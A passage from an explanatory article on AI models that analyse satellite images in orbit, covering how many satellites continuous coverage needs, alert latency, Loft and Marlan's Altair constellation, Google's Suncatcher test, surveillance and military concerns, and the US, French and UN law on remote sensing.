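### How many satellites it takes

Lasserre told Fernholz that real-time coverage of anywhere on Earth would take between 50 and 100 satellites like YAM-9. Loft operated 12 spacecraft in June 2026. How often a fleet can photograph a place depends on the number of satellites, the width of the strip each can reach and the speed at which they move over the ground:

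average gap = area of the Earth ÷ (number of satellites × width × speed)

The hypothetical satellite at 500 km has a swath of 20 km and moves over the ground at 7.06 km a second. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so with its camera pointing straight down, it passes over a given place every 42 days on average. Tilting the camera sideways by 30 degrees lets it reach ground about 290 km to either side of the track, and tilting it by 45 degrees extends this to about 520 km.

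| Camera tilt | Width within reach | 1 satellite | 12 satellites | 50 satellites | 100 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 km | 42 days | 3.5 days | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| Up to 30 degrees | 585 km | 34 hours | 2.9 hours | 41 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Up to 45 degrees | 1,045 km | 19 hours | 1.6 hours | 23 minutes | 12 minutes |

These are global averages for evenly spread satellites, including night and cloudy passes. Satellites in near-polar orbits pass close to the poles on every orbit, so the gaps at the equator are about 1.6 times as long as the average. Tilting also reduces detail. At 45 degrees the camera is about 740 km from its target instead of 500 km and views the ground at a slant, so each pixel covers about 1.5 times as much ground in one direction and 2.3 times as much in the other.

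A tilted camera still photographs only one 20 km strip at a time. With 100 satellites, an operator could check one port several times an hour, but photographing the whole planet once would take about ten hours (first row). The model would slow this down further. At 5 m per pixel, the hypothetical frame of 4,096 by 3,072 pixels covers about 20 by 15 km, and the satellite travels the 15 km in 2.2 seconds. Huang and colleagues measured 22 seconds of processing per frame, so the model could process one frame in ten.

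If "real time" means that a satellite can see any place at any moment, 100 satellites at this height are too few. Each would have to cover an equal share of the Earth's surface, a circle with a radius of almost 1,300 km. At the edge of that circle, the camera's line of sight would be at only 15 degrees to the ground, and hills and buildings would hide much of the view. If the satellites could tilt no more than 45 degrees, the fleet would need at least 600 of them. Loft's estimate makes more sense if it means checking chosen places every 10 to 40 minutes.

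The satellites' orbits also matter. Many imaging satellites use a sun-synchronous orbit, which takes them over a place at about the same local solar time each day, as 反熵 (2026) explains in *最近上天的卫星，为什么越来越“聪明”了？*. The similar light makes changes between pictures easier to see, but the fixed timing is a drawback for continuous watch. If all 50 satellites shared one such orbit and could tilt by 30 degrees, a port on the equator would be within reach for about 20 minutes and then out of reach for most of the next 12 hours, so Loft would have to spread its satellites over many orbits.

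An operator with customers in one region can get more visits from fewer satellites by choosing an orbit suited to that region's latitude. The Chinese article describes the planned Wuyang constellation of three pilot satellites and 25 operational ones. The constellation's first satellite is to use an orbit inclined at 39 degrees to the equator. A satellite on that orbit spends nearly twice as much time near the latitude of Guangzhou as one on a near-polar orbit, but it never comes within range of Paris.

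### Getting the alert to someone who can act

In September 2026, Loft and its partner Marlan Space, an investor in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced a fleet of 50 satellites. Their press release, *World's Largest AI Infrastructure in Space announced by the president* (Hoban, 2026), promises alerts within seconds and calls 50 satellites the threshold for a permanent service, because one would always be close to an event. But with 50 satellites spread evenly, the nearest one could still be about 1,800 km from the event and flying in the wrong direction.

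A response within seconds is also possible only once a satellite has seen the event. Suppose floodwater reaches the quay just after a satellite has passed. With 50 satellites that can tilt by 30 degrees, the next view comes about 41 minutes later on average. The model might then take 20 seconds to describe the picture. A satellite that has to wait for a ground station may hold the answer for much of an orbit, so a fast service needs a relay like the one that carried CogniSAT-6's ship reports. The relay must always be available, and it also lets the operator send a new prompt without waiting for a pass.

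Laser links to the ground solve a different problem, the shortage of capacity for full images. According to 反熵, the Chinese satellite AIRSAT-02 sent 12.656 terabits to the ground by laser at 120 gigabits a second, a speed at which that much data takes less than two minutes to send. But the beam is narrow and cloud can block it, so operators still need radio, particularly for flood warnings in bad weather.

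### Flights and agreements since April

JPL has agreed to keep flying its software with Loft. On 23 June 2026, Loft Orbital (2026) announced that its satellites would host demonstrations for Federated Autonomous MEasurement (FAME), a project funded by NASA's Earth Science Technology Office. The flights were to begin that month, with more on new satellites in 2027 and 2028. The project includes tests in which a detection by one satellite prompts further observations without a command from the ground. In JPL's earlier work with CogniSAT-6, a single satellite had to complete the detection and the second picture within 90 seconds. With links between satellites, a second satellite could arrive many minutes later with a different instrument and still observe a fire that the first had found.

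The commercial plan is much larger. Orbitworks, a joint venture that Marlan and Loft formed in 2024, builds the satellites in Abu Dhabi. Its first constellation, Altair, has ten satellites. *UAE's space industry expands with more private satellites* (Dudley, 2026) reports that the French space agency CNES bought capacity on Altair in August. On 9 September, the partners announced Altair-Next Gen, a fleet of 50 satellites, in Paris with President Emmanuel Macron present. The release describes a $1 billion investment by a consortium, while Boursorama's *Espace* (2026) describes a contract of the same value between Marlan and Loft. The French AI company Mistral has joined the consortium. Customers are to choose models from several providers in an application store and run them on shared satellites.

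The first Altair satellite launched on 2 October, according to The National's *First UAE-built commercial satellite completes historic launch in major step forward* (2026). The launch shows that the factory can deliver a satellite. The promised service still depends on the other satellites, the links between them and models that customers can rely on. Hoban's release cites the YAM-9 demonstration as Loft's best-known AI work, which consisted of two captures by July.

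Other operators are also developing onboard image analysis, mostly with narrower models. Planet so far uses its onboard computers only to detect objects such as aeroplanes, but a spokesperson told Fernholz that the company was researching other uses, including VLMs. In China, a rocket launched two radar satellites on 17 September, one with a computer that can form the radar image and identify targets on board. Four more radar satellites with onboard processing followed two days later. Radar works at night and through cloud, which removes two of the largest gaps in a continuous watch. But a radar picture records how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves, so a model trained mostly on ordinary photographs may well misread it.

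Google's Suncatcher satellite, which has had the most publicity, has the least to do with watching the Earth. Google (2025) announced the project as a way to one day run large-scale machine learning in space on solar power. On 30 October 2026, Google published the satellite's first AI response, a haiku by the model Gemma 4. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* that Google sent the prompt during a pass over a ground station and received the poem as the satellite flew over Svalbard. The team then asked for limericks and for reports on the satellite's systems.

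Google asked Gemma 4 for a haiku in the voice of an AI chip orbiting the Earth. The poem begins "Blue marble below", a common phrase in writing about space, not a description of something the model saw. The test showed that one of Google's data-centre chips could run a language model in orbit and return a coherent answer. All the reported prompts were text, so the test provided no evidence about how well Gemma 4 reads satellite images.

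Google plans to test how well the chips withstand heat and radiation, then launch two satellites in 2027 with more power and laser links between them. It has since booked a launch for Suncatcher satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). The project could still affect Earth observation through Planet, which is working with Google on the satellites. Planet describes computing in space as part of its plans for Owl, its next mission (Via Satellite, 2025, *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot*). An imaging satellite with a laser link could send doubtful pictures to a larger model in orbit instead of waiting for analysis on the ground.

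### Fires, borders and military customers

Supporters of the technology first point to its use in disasters. Lasserre says JPL's project applies AI where it matters most, to urgent decisions on Earth, and Loft cites wildfires and floods in its announcement. An early report of a fire is useful even if it gets the fire's size slightly wrong, because a crew can check it. Loft also presents removing humans from the processing loop as an advantage, since people take time to look at pictures.

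That advantage also worries critics. ScienceAlert calls the level of surveillance such a fleet would allow potentially concerning, and says leaving high-stakes image interpretation to AI raises huge ethical questions. Pixel Magazine's *Constelação Altair* (2026) asks who will control what the models see, infer and share, and notes that Gulf money is funding the constellation. Both articles are concerned with what the finished system would make possible, and neither reports any misuse.

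In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made the fullest version of this argument about cameras on the ground. He argued that people had tolerated huge numbers of cameras partly because nobody had time to watch most of the footage, and that software able to watch all of it would remove this protection. A similar limit has protected people from surveillance by satellite. An analyst who has to pay for each picture and then study it will look at only a few places, and will have good reasons for choosing them. A standing instruction would let the analyst check thousands of places with little money or effort, even when the reasons are weak.

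One reply is that satellites can't recognise anybody, because with 50 cm pixels a person standing in a field fills about one pixel. A similar argument failed in Baltimore, where in 2020 the police had a company photograph most of the city from aeroplanes for up to 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, but the police could follow a dot back to a house or match it with footage from a street camera. The ACLU represented residents who sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

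The aeroplanes over Baltimore took a picture every second. If a satellite returns every 21 minutes, a person walking at 5 km an hour moves about 1.8 km between pictures, and a car on a main road perhaps 20 km, so nobody could follow either through a city. Places are much easier to watch than people. A government could count the vehicles outside an opposition party's office or the tents in a refugee camp several times a day, even in a country that would never let its aircraft in.

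Loft's design may protect bystanders somewhat, because fewer pictures of them reach the ground if the satellite sends only matches. But the protection depends on the prompt, which the people being watched never see, and deleting the other pictures makes it harder to investigate a complaint later. A log of every prompt and alert, open to an outside inspector, would address part of this without keeping the images.

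Military use is part of the plan. Preston told ScienceAlert that Loft supports civil, commercial and defence missions, and the release for Altair-Next Gen lists French, European and Emirati government users, along with port security. These uses are hard to separate by software, because a coastguard looking for illegal fishing and a navy looking for a blockade runner could both ask for ships longer than 50 m that aren't broadcasting their position.

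The consequences of a mistake depend on the use. If Gemma 3 mistakes a patch of calm water for oil, the coastguard wastes a flight. If a model mistakes a fuel lorry for a missile launcher, a commander may have only minutes to find the error, and the satellite may have sent a sentence instead of a picture. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2019 that people must keep control and judgement over uses of AI in armed conflict that put lives at risk. Loft describes a system that reports to people, and nobody involved has proposed letting a VLM choose targets. But a person who receives only the words "missile launcher, two crew" has little basis for judgement, so sending the picture with every military alert would be a sensible minimum.

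### What the law covers

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to operate a private satellite that images the Earth. This requirement comes from the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992. Since 2020, licence conditions have depended mainly on whether customers can already buy similar data elsewhere. The rules are lightest for companies whose data foreign competitors can match. For more capable satellites, the government can temporarily limit taking or distributing images to protect national security. It can also attach extra temporary conditions if such a satellite has an entirely new capability.

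The licence covers the satellite and its data, and is required whether a computer on board or an analyst on the ground studies the pictures. The Act has no separate test for the analysis, so it does not specify how accurate a model must be, which prompts a customer may send or who must check an alert. An order to stop photographing an area would also stop the onboard analysis, because the model would have no image to work on. It is less clear whether an order that limits only the distribution of images would apply if the satellite sent a sentence describing an image instead.

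The distinction matters most for countries under observation. A US licensee must let a foreign government obtain "unenhanced data" about its own territory on reasonable terms. The Act defines this as data that is raw or has had only basic corrections, and specifically excludes conclusions drawn from the data. An alert such as "New construction 2 km from the border" is a conclusion. On a plain reading, the licensee would have to offer the image but not the alert, and would have nothing to offer if the satellite had already deleted the image.

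The United Nations went further in its 1986 principles on remote sensing, which give a country access to "analysed information" about its territory as well as to images. But the principles aren't binding, and they cover only remote sensing for natural resources, land use and the environment, not military surveillance. Neither the principles nor the US Act requires a satellite operator to ask a country's permission before photographing it.

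American law may not be the main law for the new fleet, since a French company will hold Altair-Next Gen and Orbitworks will run satellite operations from Abu Dhabi. France's 2008 space law requires companies that program certain Earth observation satellites, or receive their data, to declare the activity, and it lets the government restrict them to protect defence and foreign policy. Because the law covers programming, it seems to fit a standing prompt better than the US definition. But it protects the interests of the French state and gives no rights to a person living beside the border.

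Privacy law fills some of this gap. The Baltimore ruling limits the police, and in *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986) the US Supreme Court suggested that watching private property with satellite technology might require a warrant. Both cases concern government searches, so they don't stop a company from selling alerts about a competitor's factory. The European Union's AI Act, whose requirements are taking effect in stages, classifies some systems that detect people for border control as high-risk. But it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a fleet with government customers may do much of its work for those purposes.
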